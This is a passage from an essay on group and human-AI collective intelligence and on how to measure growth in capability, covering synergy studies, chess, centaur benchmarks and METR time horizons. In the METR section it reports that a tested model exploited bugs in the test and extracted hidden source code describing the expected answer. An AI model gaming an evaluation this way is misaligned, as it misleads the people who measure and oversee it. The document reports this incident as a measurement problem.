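Later studies disagree about almost every part of this. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, an experiment from the same line of research, found a first factor that explained 49% of the variance in face-to-face groups and 41% in text-only groups. But two other researchers found no general factor in online groups, which they reported in *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017).

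*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) is the most direct challenge to the idea that *c* belongs to the group. Based on three studies with 312 people in total, it attributes around 80% of the differences in group performance to the members' individual IQ. If that is right, *c* mostly measures the members indirectly. The sample was less than half the size of the original, but the gap between 80% and a correlation of 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation, is hard to explain by chance alone.

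Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined the evidence and argued that it was not yet enough to conclude that a general factor exists. In any such battery, a few groups may hardly try and so do badly at everything, which makes scores on all the tasks correlate even if no group has a general ability. The original data also give some reason for doubt. In the first study, *c* had a correlation of 0.86 with the matrix puzzles but only 0.38 with brainstorming, so it accounted for about 14% of the variation in how well groups brainstormed. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

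Pooling more data has helped a little. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the group worked together predicted this factor best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. This is by far the largest analysis, but two of its five authors, Woolley and Malone, also worked on the 2010 paper. The finding that individual skill was the second-best predictor partly supports Bates and Gupta.

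*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) is a more sceptical analysis from the same year. Across 857 groups, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, accounting for about 7% of the variation. The correlation for members' IQ was lower, at 0.06, but that estimate came from only five samples. Rowe and colleagues also found that most studies of *c* hadn't controlled for members' intelligence.

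Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. *High-performing teams* found that two factors fit better than one. It also describes a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several for tasks that involve conflict, planning or creativity. Most paid work looks more like the second kind. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the 22 studies and now favour a hierarchy containing three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

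Some small groups seem to be consistently better than others across structured tasks, and the way their members work together matters. But this group ability predicts performance on new tasks only moderately well, and researchers have not settled how much of it would remain after properly measuring and accounting for members' individual abilities. The groups studied were also very different from a chip firm, since they consisted of strangers who worked together for an afternoon, and most had almost no tools.

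### Beating the person, or beating the better partner

*Collective intelligence in teams* separates research on a team's general ability from research on synergy, which occurs when a combination does better than its best member alone. A pair can have synergy on one task without having any general ability. Most research on people with machines is about synergy, and much of it uses an easier comparison, between the person with the machine and the person alone.

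*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows the difference. The experiment varied only the task. Participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and received advice from AI systems that were each right 73% of the time.

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
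| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Change from people alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Change from the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

The AI's uplift was larger for hotel reviews, but only the bird task produced synergy. The AI alone was better at catching fake reviews than people and the AI working together.

The reason probably lies in how people handled disagreements. The following estimates assume that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and that a pair never gets a case right if both would have got it wrong. On hotel reviews, exactly one of them would be right in about 48% of cases. Always siding with the AI would settle 69% of those disagreements correctly, but the pairs' overall result implies that people settled only about 60% correctly. On birds, exactly one would be right in about 36% of cases. People who always trusted themselves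 would settle 61% of these correctly, while the pairs settled about 86% correctly. The real mistakes may not have been independent, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that people who knew something about birds also knew when to follow the AI.

A pair can't gain this way by knowing only who is better on average. If all I know is that one adviser is right 73% of the time and the other 55%, I should follow the first one every time. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a more general result: synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining the two uses only their overall accuracy. A person or system has to recognise the cases in which the weaker partner is right.

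### Freestyle chess

Chess is the best-known example of a human-machine partnership, and of one that stopped being useful. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León in which both could consult a computer. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of players and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers at once, in a field that included grandmasters with computers.

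Kasparov wrote about the result in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010. He thought the amateurs won because they were very good at directing their programs to look deeply into positions, and that this made up for their opponents' stronger chess. He also wrote that a strong player with an ordinary laptop could beat Hydra, a specialised chess machine playing without human help.

The tournament became a popular argument for human-machine teams, although one winner isn't much evidence about what makes a team good. The amateurs might have been lucky or had better hardware. Their win still illustrates why a composite can't be judged by adding up its parts, because they were worse at chess than many of their rivals and could buy much the same programs.

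The programs kept improving. Supporters of freestyle chess still saw a role for the human in the early 2010s, but by the end of that decade it was hard to find evidence that a person added much to the best engines. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines, nearly all top-level games are now drawn, so any human skill that remains is hard to detect from the results.

The bird example shows why the person's contribution shrinks. If the AI's accuracy rose from 73% to 99% while the person's stayed at 81%, they would disagree in about a fifth of cases, but the person would be right in only about 4% of those disagreements. Even with perfect judgement about when to overrule the AI, the pair would be less than one percentage point more accurate than the AI alone, and if the person were even slightly overconfident, the pair would be less accurate than the AI.

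### A hundred experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for synergy across 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine studies that used different scores, they expressed each of 370 results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

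| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All tasks, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions, against the better of the two | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content, against the better of the two | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better alone, against people alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
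| AI better alone, against AI alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people considerably, but the combination did worse than the better of the two partners alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that this was the team's most surprising finding. The last two rows show the same pattern as the bird and hotel tasks, but across a whole literature. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so it isn't very surprising that people who were weaker than the AI often lost some of its advantage.

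The result for creative work is more encouraging but much less certain. Only 34 of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people wrote or drew something, and their average gain could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work gives people and machines more to divide between them because it often mixes inspiration with routine filling-in. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, with a confidence interval that easily included zero.

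The design probably makes synergy look a little rarer than it is. It compares each team with whichever partner scored higher, and because luck affects the scores, this sets the baseline too high. The analysis also excludes tasks that neither partner could do alone, where enthusiasts for composite systems would expect the largest gains. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pairing.

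### What newer studies add

Most of those experiments tested AI systems that suggested an answer, often from a fixed set of options. People now usually work with chatbots, which they can question and correct. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for AI, into conversations between a user and one of two language models. They collected 7,336 conversations and found that the model's accuracy alone did not predict how well people would do with it, so AI test scores are a poor substitute for testing people and models together.

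*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Studies that explained the AI's advice to people tended to show synergy if they also told people whether their answers were right, and losses if they didn't. This suggests that people need practice to learn when an AI is reliable, and that short experiments underestimate what a pair could do. The evidence is tentative because the studies also differed in other ways.

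*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found benefits from combining people and AI on a creative search task. People explored widely, while the AI was better at improving on promising ideas. Pairing two language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, produced only marginal gains. This is decent evidence that partners have to differ in how they approach a problem for the pairing to help much.

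Programming is a harder test of what a person can add. *CentaurEval* (2025) compares people, AI and the two together on coding problems chosen to leave room for collaboration. Of the 15 people who did best, 12 reported using the AI for high-level reasoning about the solution, and an expert analysis of the logs supported this. But strong programmers may simply be the ones who like to discuss strategy. And because of how the problems were chosen, the results don't measure how often collaboration helps in ordinary work.

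The earlier average still stands. These results suggest that people have more to contribute when they work with chatbots than they did with the old decision aids, at least on open-ended problems and with some practice. But chess is a reason not to assume that the contribution will last, and several of the models in these studies have already been replaced by much better ones.

### Ability alone and ability with an AI

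If some people are much better than others at working with AI, a composite's performance depends on something that neither a test of the person nor a test of the AI will show. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to measure it with item response theory, the method behind many school and university entrance exams. In its simplest form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

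1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

where *e* is about 2.718. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. Because the model estimates the difficulty of each question at the same time, it can compare people who answered different ones.

Riedl and Weidmann modelled each person as having two abilities, *θ* (theta) for working alone and *κ* (kappa) for working with an AI. If working with AI required only the ability to work alone, or if AI gave everyone the same boost, *κ* could be predicted from *θ*. They fitted the model to data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without help from one of two language models.

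They found that the two abilities were distinct, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives the statistical evidence. A model with separate abilities scored 50.9 points better on a measure of how well it predicts answers it hasn't seen. The difference is about five times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. People also didn't seem to be just passing on the AI's answers, because those who did well with it on problems it could solve generally also did well on problems it couldn't solve alone.

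Theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows and believes, was associated with how well people performed with an AI but not with how well they performed alone. This fits the 2010 finding about social sensitivity in human groups surprisingly well. Explaining a problem to a chatbot requires guessing what it has misinterpreted, which is presumably a similar skill to explaining the problem to a colleague.

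Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. They call this synergy, but they compare the results with those of people working alone, so in the stricter sense it is only uplift. A blog post about the study, *Your smartest employees might be your worst AI collaborators* (2025), reports that GPT-4o alone got 71% right, Llama alone 39%, and people using Llama 78%. If these second-hand figures are correct, people using Llama did better than either model alone, which would be synergy in the stricter sense.

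The study comes closer than most to measuring a general ability of human-machine pairs, but doesn't quite do so, because *κ* describes how well a person works with AI on only one family of reasoning problems. To find a general factor, researchers would have to show that pairs that do well on these problems also do well at, say, design, negotiation and planning. The method is also limited as a way to compare machines. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, 2026) examines how it can mislead when the set of AI models is small, and this study used only two models, despite its large sample of 667 people.

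### Benchmarks for people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve a task together. They think that testing machines without people encourages developers to build replacements for workers instead of tools for them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains the method, which borrows from the way economists describe a factory:

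*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is the score, *K* is the AI's computing budget and *L* is human time in minutes. Setting *K* to zero gives the score of the person alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the score of the AI alone.

Suppose a person scores 50 after 30 minutes, the AI scores 60 alone, and together they score 72 with the same budgets. The AI adds 22 points to the person's score, and the person adds 12 to the AI's. If another 30 minutes raises the joint score to 75, the extra time adds a tenth of a point per minute. This is close to the measure Hanson wanted of how much output changes with each input. It also prevents a pair from seeming more capable only because it used more resources.

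In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar proposal with a longer list of things to measure, including whether users learn anything and whether they rely on the AI when they should. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. They also note that tests of whether an AI could help somebody build a weapon are already tests of a human-AI team.

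The obvious objection to including people in a benchmark is that it becomes much slower and more expensive to run. Kulveit and colleagues would start with cheap automated tests, then use AI models that imitate users, and bring in real participants only for systems close to release. They admit that simulated users would probably show less tiredness, bias and variety than real people. That seems a serious weakness, because how well a person and an AI work together depends partly on theory of mind.

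### A battery for composite systems

The idea of testing a human and a computer as one subject is older than chatbots. In *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 1*, Rodriguez and Pepe (2009) hoped that psychologists would one day remove intelligence tests' biases towards a particular culture, set of senses or species, so that a test could treat the pair as one "autonomous, intelligent entity". They compared the computer to the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory, which would not look intelligent on its own. The comparison is a fair reply to the objection that the computer isn't intelligent alone, but it doesn't show that the combination has a general ability. Rodriguez and Pepe didn't build the test.

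A battery that could show a general ability would need much more varied tasks than studies have used so far. It should include open-ended work as well as puzzles, and some problems that neither the person nor the machine can solve alone. The problems would have to be new, or a composite with an internet connection could look up the answers. Researchers should also test each person and each machine separately. Many studies didn't measure the members, which is partly why the dispute over *c* has lasted so long.

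A study would have to hold resources constant, including working time, computing budget and money for outside help, or the general factor might mostly measure wealth. The choice of AIs also affects what the factor measures. If every person uses the same AI, the factor will mostly reflect differences between people. If some have a very weak AI and others a very strong one, those with the strong one will do better at nearly everything, and the factor will mostly measure which AI they have. A good design would pair each person with several AIs and each AI with many people, then check whether particular pairs do better across tasks than one would predict from the person and the AI separately.

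The tests would also need repeating, because people learn to work with a tool, some lose skills they no longer practise, and the AI itself may change between sessions. A group that does well for one afternoon may not be the same kind of unit as a firm that does well for ten years.

Researchers usually set factor scores so that the sample average is zero. Such scores work well for ranking composites, but repeating the test won't show whether all of them have improved. If every composite improved by the same amount, the scores would stay the same. To detect that improvement, researchers would have to keep some of the old tasks secret, reuse them and score the new results on the original scale.

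## In what units could growth in capability be stated?

Yearly percentages and doubling times both describe growth as a ratio between amounts. If capability grows by 10% a year, for example, this year's amount is 1.1 times last year's. Such ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the quantity. Ten kilometres is twice as far as five, and the ratio is the same in miles. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, and the ratio changes when the same temperatures are converted to 68°F and 50°F.

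### IQ points and chess ratings

IQ has no true zero either. Test makers give a new test to a large sample of people, call the average result 100 and usually set one standard deviation at 15 points. Someone who scores 130 did better than about 98% of the sample, which doesn't make them 30% more intelligent than average. Each new version of a test is scored against a new sample, so the average stays at 100 even when everybody improves. *SRG 4* notes that people gained about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, but researchers could see this only by scoring later generations against the old averages.

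Elo ratings, which chess players use, are more informative because a gap between two ratings has the same meaning anywhere on the scale. If the gap is *d*, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so a player with a 200-point advantage should take about 76% of them. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave all these predictions the same, and for that reason a player who rises from 1,000 to 2,000 hasn't doubled anything. The odds of winning can double, and do so with roughly every 120 points, but only against a particular opponent at a particular game.

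Percentages do have a true zero, but they also have a ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of HLE, a very difficult exam for AI models. The best score was 13.4% when the exam came out, and a later model, Gemini 3.1, scored 44.7%. The score more than tripled, but it can't triple again because that would take it past 100%. It is also difficult to say how much harder HLE is than MMLU, the older test used for the ChatBench conversations.

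### Three computers

Bostrom's equation for progress towards superintelligence gives the rate of change in intelligence, so it needs a unit of intelligence. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, another post from Grace's reading group, a participant asked how much smarter each of three computers of different power was than the others. The second computer might calculate twice as many square roots as the first in the same time, which would make it look twice as smart, but forecast the weather only a fixed number of days further ahead, which would make it look smarter by a constant amount.

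In the following invented figures, each computer is twice as fast as the one before, and each extra day of forecasting takes twice as much computation.

| | Square roots per second | Days of useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First computer | 1 million | 10 |
| Second computer | 2 million | 11 |
| Third computer | 4 million | 12 |

Nobody in the discussion could say how much smarter each computer was. One participant suggested measuring productivity instead, but another objected that professional sport is extremely productive in money terms without being much of an intellectual achievement.

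Both columns use ratio scales, since zero square roots and zero days are true zeros. Yet the first shows growth of 100% at each step, while the second shows 10% and then 9%. The difference comes from a logarithm. If a quantity *x* starts at *x*₀ and doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years

*x* = *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*), and log₂ *x* = log₂ *x*₀ + *t*/*d*

The second expression gives a straight line. Someone who counts square roots will therefore see explosive growth where a weather forecaster sees slow, steady progress, and neither is mistaken. A ratio scale lets us state a growth rate, but it doesn't show that the chosen unit is the one that matters.

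A recent claim about AI progress depends on the choice of unit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured in points on an index that combines many benchmarks. Speeds can be compared in points even if the index has no true zero. But the conclusion that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point further down.

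### Time and money

The simplest unit is the time it takes to finish a fixed task, which Engelbart used to show how much tying a brick to a pencil slows writing. It works well until the task becomes trivial. Someone who finishes a calculation in fifteen seconds on a calculator spends nearly all of that time pressing keys, so a calculator a million times faster would hardly reduce it. The test also needs a minimum standard of quality, because otherwise a system could score better by doing worse work.

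When a system includes hired help, the time saved depends on whose time is counted. Ten drafters may finish in one day what takes an architect ten days. This cuts the elapsed time by 90%, but the total hours of work stay the same.

The cost of a fixed result combines the architect's hours, the drafters' wages and the computer rental in one figure. However, capability can grow when measured by time but shrink when measured by cost, as it did for the architect whose output rose tenfold while the cost of each design doubled. Reports of growth should therefore specify whether the deadline or the budget is held constant.

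Costs also fall when freelancers cut their rates, even if the system works as before. Economists would recalculate the cost at the prices of a fixed year, which removes this effect but also hides the benefit when computing becomes cheaper. It seems best to publish both, because the cost at current prices shows what a client can afford to achieve, while the cost at fixed prices shows whether the system needs fewer hours and machines.

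### How many people would it take?

The unaided-labour equivalent is the amount of unaided work that would match what a composite system does. If we treat pencil and paper as part of ordinary education, the calculator user who multiplies sixteen times faster is equivalent to sixteen people with pencils. The unit has a true zero, is easy to understand, and lets us add up very different kinds of work.

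Labour equivalent fails as a unit when no number of unaided people could do the task. A million people without a microscope can't count the bacteria in a drop of water, so the labour equivalent of one biologist with a microscope is infinite. One such task makes the average over all tasks infinite too, so a much better microscope wouldn't improve the biologist's score.

A practical solution is to compare the system with people who have a stated set of older tools, such as the equipment of an ordinary laboratory in 2010. This keeps most answers finite, but it measures growth only since 2010.

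Employers can also ask how many colleagues people would give up to keep a tool. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers would trade a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. By that measure, 60 people with the agents are worth 100 without them, so each person with the agents is equivalent to about 1.7 without. By contrast, The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

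Both figures are opinions, and the companies, models and questions differed, but a sevenfold gap still needs explaining. Part of the reason may be that people do more of whatever has become easy. Someone who runs a hundred small experiments instead of eight can truthfully report twelve times the output, even if the best eight would have been nearly as useful to the team.

### METR's time horizon

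Another approach is to find the hardest task that a system can complete at a given success rate. This needs a unit of difficulty, and money isn't always a good one. METR (2026) noted that on SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job didn't correlate with an AI model's chance of completing it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, uses skilled-human time instead. METR hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results. In a simplified form, the curve is

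chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*)

where *t* is the task's length in human time, *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Suppose *h* is one hour and *s* is 1. The agent then has a 50% chance on a one-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, but it reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person 36 seconds. "A one-hour horizon" therefore means little without the success rate.

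If ability and difficulty are the logarithms of *h* and *t*, this formula differs only in steepness from the one Riedl and Weidmann used for people working with AI. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers, which gives a scale like Elo. METR derives difficulty from the time a task takes, so it can describe growth as a doubling of the horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. The horizon is stated in the time people take to do a task, not the time an agent can work by itself, and agents usually finish successful tasks several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a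 third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code may finish a two-hour task much faster.

### A horizon for a person with tools

The same method could measure a composite system if the test had a time limit, since a person with a month to spare will finish most week-long tasks. One group of architects could do each task with a reference set of tools to establish how long it takes. Another group would get the tools under study and eight hours per task. With only the reference tools, their horizon should be close to eight hours. If it is 40 hours with the tools under study, a person can use them to do in a day what takes a working week with the reference tools.

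The reference tools matter because a METR hour is an hour of work by a skilled person at a computer. METR's professionals generally had the same computer facilities as the AI agents.

METR deliberately excludes long jobs that people could easily split up, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This is a sensible way to define difficulty, but it doesn't measure how much sooner a thousand people could finish the problems by working in parallel. A collective system should do best at this kind of work, so a composite needs a second figure for how much work it can do in a given time.

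In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people from too narrow a group. The tasks involve no interaction with other agents, for example, and seldom penalize mistakes. For a person with freelancers, such tasks would leave out the work of managing them. The objection about the people matters less for growth rates than for the horizons themselves. If every human time is twice what it should be, so is every horizon, and the doubling time doesn't change. But if the errors are proportionally larger for long tasks, the growth rate will be wrong too.

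### Above sixteen hours

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models failed few of METR's. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the others.

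In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

Errors in the human times bias the horizons. If METR labels a three-hour task as 30 hours of work, a model that completes it gets credit for a 30-hour task. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated very tentatively that correcting such errors might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The 80% horizons should probably be higher, because some of the apparently short tasks that models fail take longer than their labels say.

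The score also depends on what counts as cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test, and once extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Testing people with tools would raise a similar problem, since most exams forbid looking up a solution even though it is good practice at work.

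METR has since added harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

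OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest a horizon much shorter than a week. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and argues that the extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. These estimates all use the same unit, so most of the disagreement must come from the tasks and how people judge success on them.

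### An architect's week

Any overall figure for capability is an average over a set of tasks, and the choice of tasks can change which system ranks first. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's capabilities index, but 164 on the software part, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

The method of averaging can matter more than the basket. Suppose an architect used to spend 10% of a 40-hour week on calculations, 30% on drawings and 60% in meetings with clients and builders. Over 20 years, new tools made the calculations 1,000 times faster and the drawings 50 times faster, but did not shorten the meetings.

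| | Old hours | Speed-up | New time for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 4 | 1,000 | 14.4 seconds |
| Drawings | 12 | 50 | 14.4 minutes |
| Meetings | 24 | 1 | 24 hours |
| Total | 40 | | about 24 hours 15 minutes |

There are at least three ways to average these speed-ups.

| Method | Gain over 20 years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time for the old week's work | 1.65 | 2.5% | 28 years |
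| Geometric mean of the speed-ups | 37 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Arithmetic mean of the speed-ups | 350 | 34% | 2.4 years |

The total is the right figure for someone who wants the old week's work done sooner. It cannot exceed 1.67, even if calculations and drawings become instant, because the meetings still take 24 hours. For the same reason, improving a single tool often makes little difference. *Superintelligence 6* supposes that Google makes its search 10% faster and that its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They would then save 0.05% of their time.

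The arithmetic mean is hard to defend. It gives 350 because one task improved by a factor of 1,000, and the result depends on whether we average the gains or the times. The new times are 0.1%, 2% and 100% of the old ones, which average 34% and imply a gain of only 2.9. The geometric mean gives 37 either way. But it weights the three tasks equally, so splitting "drawings" into plans and elevations would change the mean even though the architect's week would be the same.

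### Baskets that change

The old week is also a slightly strange thing to measure, since an architect with these tools wouldn't do the old week's work and then stop early. Suppose she still works 40 hours and divides them among tasks as before. She now does 1,000 times as many calculations and 50 times as many drawings. Her week's output would have taken 115.6 weeks with the old tools. The same person with the same tools therefore has a gain of 1.65 on the old basket of work and 115.6 on the new one.

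Economists call this an index-number problem, and they face it whenever they measure inflation. A fixed index tracks the price of the same basket of goods every year, which makes the comparison clear, but people eventually stop buying many of those goods. A chained index updates the basket regularly, measures the price change over each short period and multiplies the changes together.

If the architect's tools improved at a steady rate and she always divided her hours the same way, a chained index, which uses a new basket each year, would show growth of about 9% a year, or a factor of 5.6 over the 20 years. This seems to describe her working life better than 1.65 or 115.6. But a chained index never compares the first year's work directly with the last year's, and its result can depend on the order in which the improvements came, so a good report would also give the fixed-basket figure.

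When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raised the implied growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation.

New tasks also have no earlier completion time to compare against. A chained index can include them from the year they appear and count any later improvement, but it leaves out the gain from being able to do them at all. For a new product, economists sometimes estimate the price at which nobody would have bought it. The equivalent for a task is the longest time anyone would have been willing to spend on it.

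In Engelbart's example, an architect checks for glare from the windows, which might have taken 100 hours by hand. If she would have spent at most two hours on it, software that does the check in a minute is worth nearly two hours to her, not 100. Capping the value at the time a person would have spent also gives a finite value to tasks that no number of unaided people could do, though someone has to guess that time.

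### A protocol

No unit is good enough to use alone, but researchers could make useful comparisons over time by agreeing on the following steps in advance.

1. Fix the system boundary. For example, count one architect and her software as the system, and treat freelancers and rented computers as purchases.
2. Fix the budget, such as eight hours of the architect's time and £500 for everything she buys. Report the results at both current and fixed prices.
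3. Fix the task basket. Draw it from records of what architects really do, including the meetings, and set a minimum standard for each result. Keep some tasks secret for later rounds, and put new kinds of work in a separate basket that can change.
4. Test with and without the tools. Each architect should do some tasks each way, with chance deciding which, and the judges shouldn't know which is which. "Without" should mean the same reference tools every time.
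5. Record the time, cost and success rate for each task before averaging anything, so that readers can apply their own weights.
6. Repeat the test every few years with new participants, and include the old tools if they still run.

Suppose a team of architects passes the following number of equally difficult design tasks within the same budget.

| | First test | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| With the reference tools | 10 | 9 |
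| With the tools of the day | 20 | 45 |

Capability with current tools has grown by a factor of 2.25, or about 18% a year. The uplift has grown faster, from 2 to 5, because the architects have become slightly worse at working without the newer tools. If the later team also tries the first test's software and passes 24 tasks, better use of the same software accounts for a factor of 1.2, and the newer tools for the remaining factor of about 1.9.

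## How fast has capability grown by the measures that exist?

Nobody has kept a test like that running for twenty years, on architects or anyone else, so estimates of past growth rely on data series collected for other reasons. Most of these series count a part of the composite system, such as its computers, or track the price of something it uses. A few measure a result, such as a lit room or a year's output. Growth rates across all the series range from about 1% to 86% a year, except for one series that is falling.

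### The world's computers, cables and disks

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated how much information humanity's machines could handle between 1986 and 2007. The capacity of general-purpose computers, from pocket calculators to supercomputers, grew by 58% a year. Two-way telecommunication grew by 28% a year, storage by 23% and broadcasting by 6%. The Technium, a technology blog, converts these rates into doubling times of 18 months for computing, 34 for telecommunication and 40 for storage.

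*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012) revised some of these figures slightly upwards, to 61% a year for general-purpose computing, about 25% for storage and 7% for broadcasting. It also estimated growth of 86% a year for chips that do one job inside another device, such as a modem, a microwave oven or a graphics card. General-purpose machines had 41% of the world's computing capacity in 1986 but only 3% in 2007. Counting only what most people call computers therefore leaves out nearly all of the 2007 capacity, but including the rest adds a vast number of chips for drawing video games.

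Hilbert and López added up books, vinyl records and hard disks by converting each into the number of bits it would hold with the best available compression. They counted every copy, so a thousand copies of a newspaper count as a thousand times as much information as one. Their methods appendix, *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate* (2012), explains that communication covers only what people transmitted, while storage and computing cover everything installed, so a computer that is switched off for 20 hours a day still counts in full. The 58% growth rate for computing therefore measures installed capacity, while the 28% rate for telecommunication measures use.

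The 2012 article's total of 1,150 exabytes (billion billion bytes) for all communication in 2007 is probably a mistake. The article gives 432 exabytes for 1986, which would mean growth of 4.8% a year, and that is impossible if broadcasting grew by 7% and telecommunication by 28%. The article also puts storage in 2007 at 309 exabytes, or 16% of that year's communication, which implies a total of about 1,900. The 2011 abstract gives almost 2,000, so communication probably grew by about 7% a year.

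Hilbert and López measured only technology because they assumed that people's biological capacity to process information had stayed roughly constant, perhaps for millennia. This is reasonable for their purpose, but the series therefore covers the tools in a composite system and not what people do with them. If a family replaces its television with a sharper one and watches the same programmes, the broadcasting figure may rise even though the family can't do anything new.

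### Computing since the human calculator

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimated that computer performance had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. Spread over a century, the two figures give similar growth rates of 33% and 38% a year.

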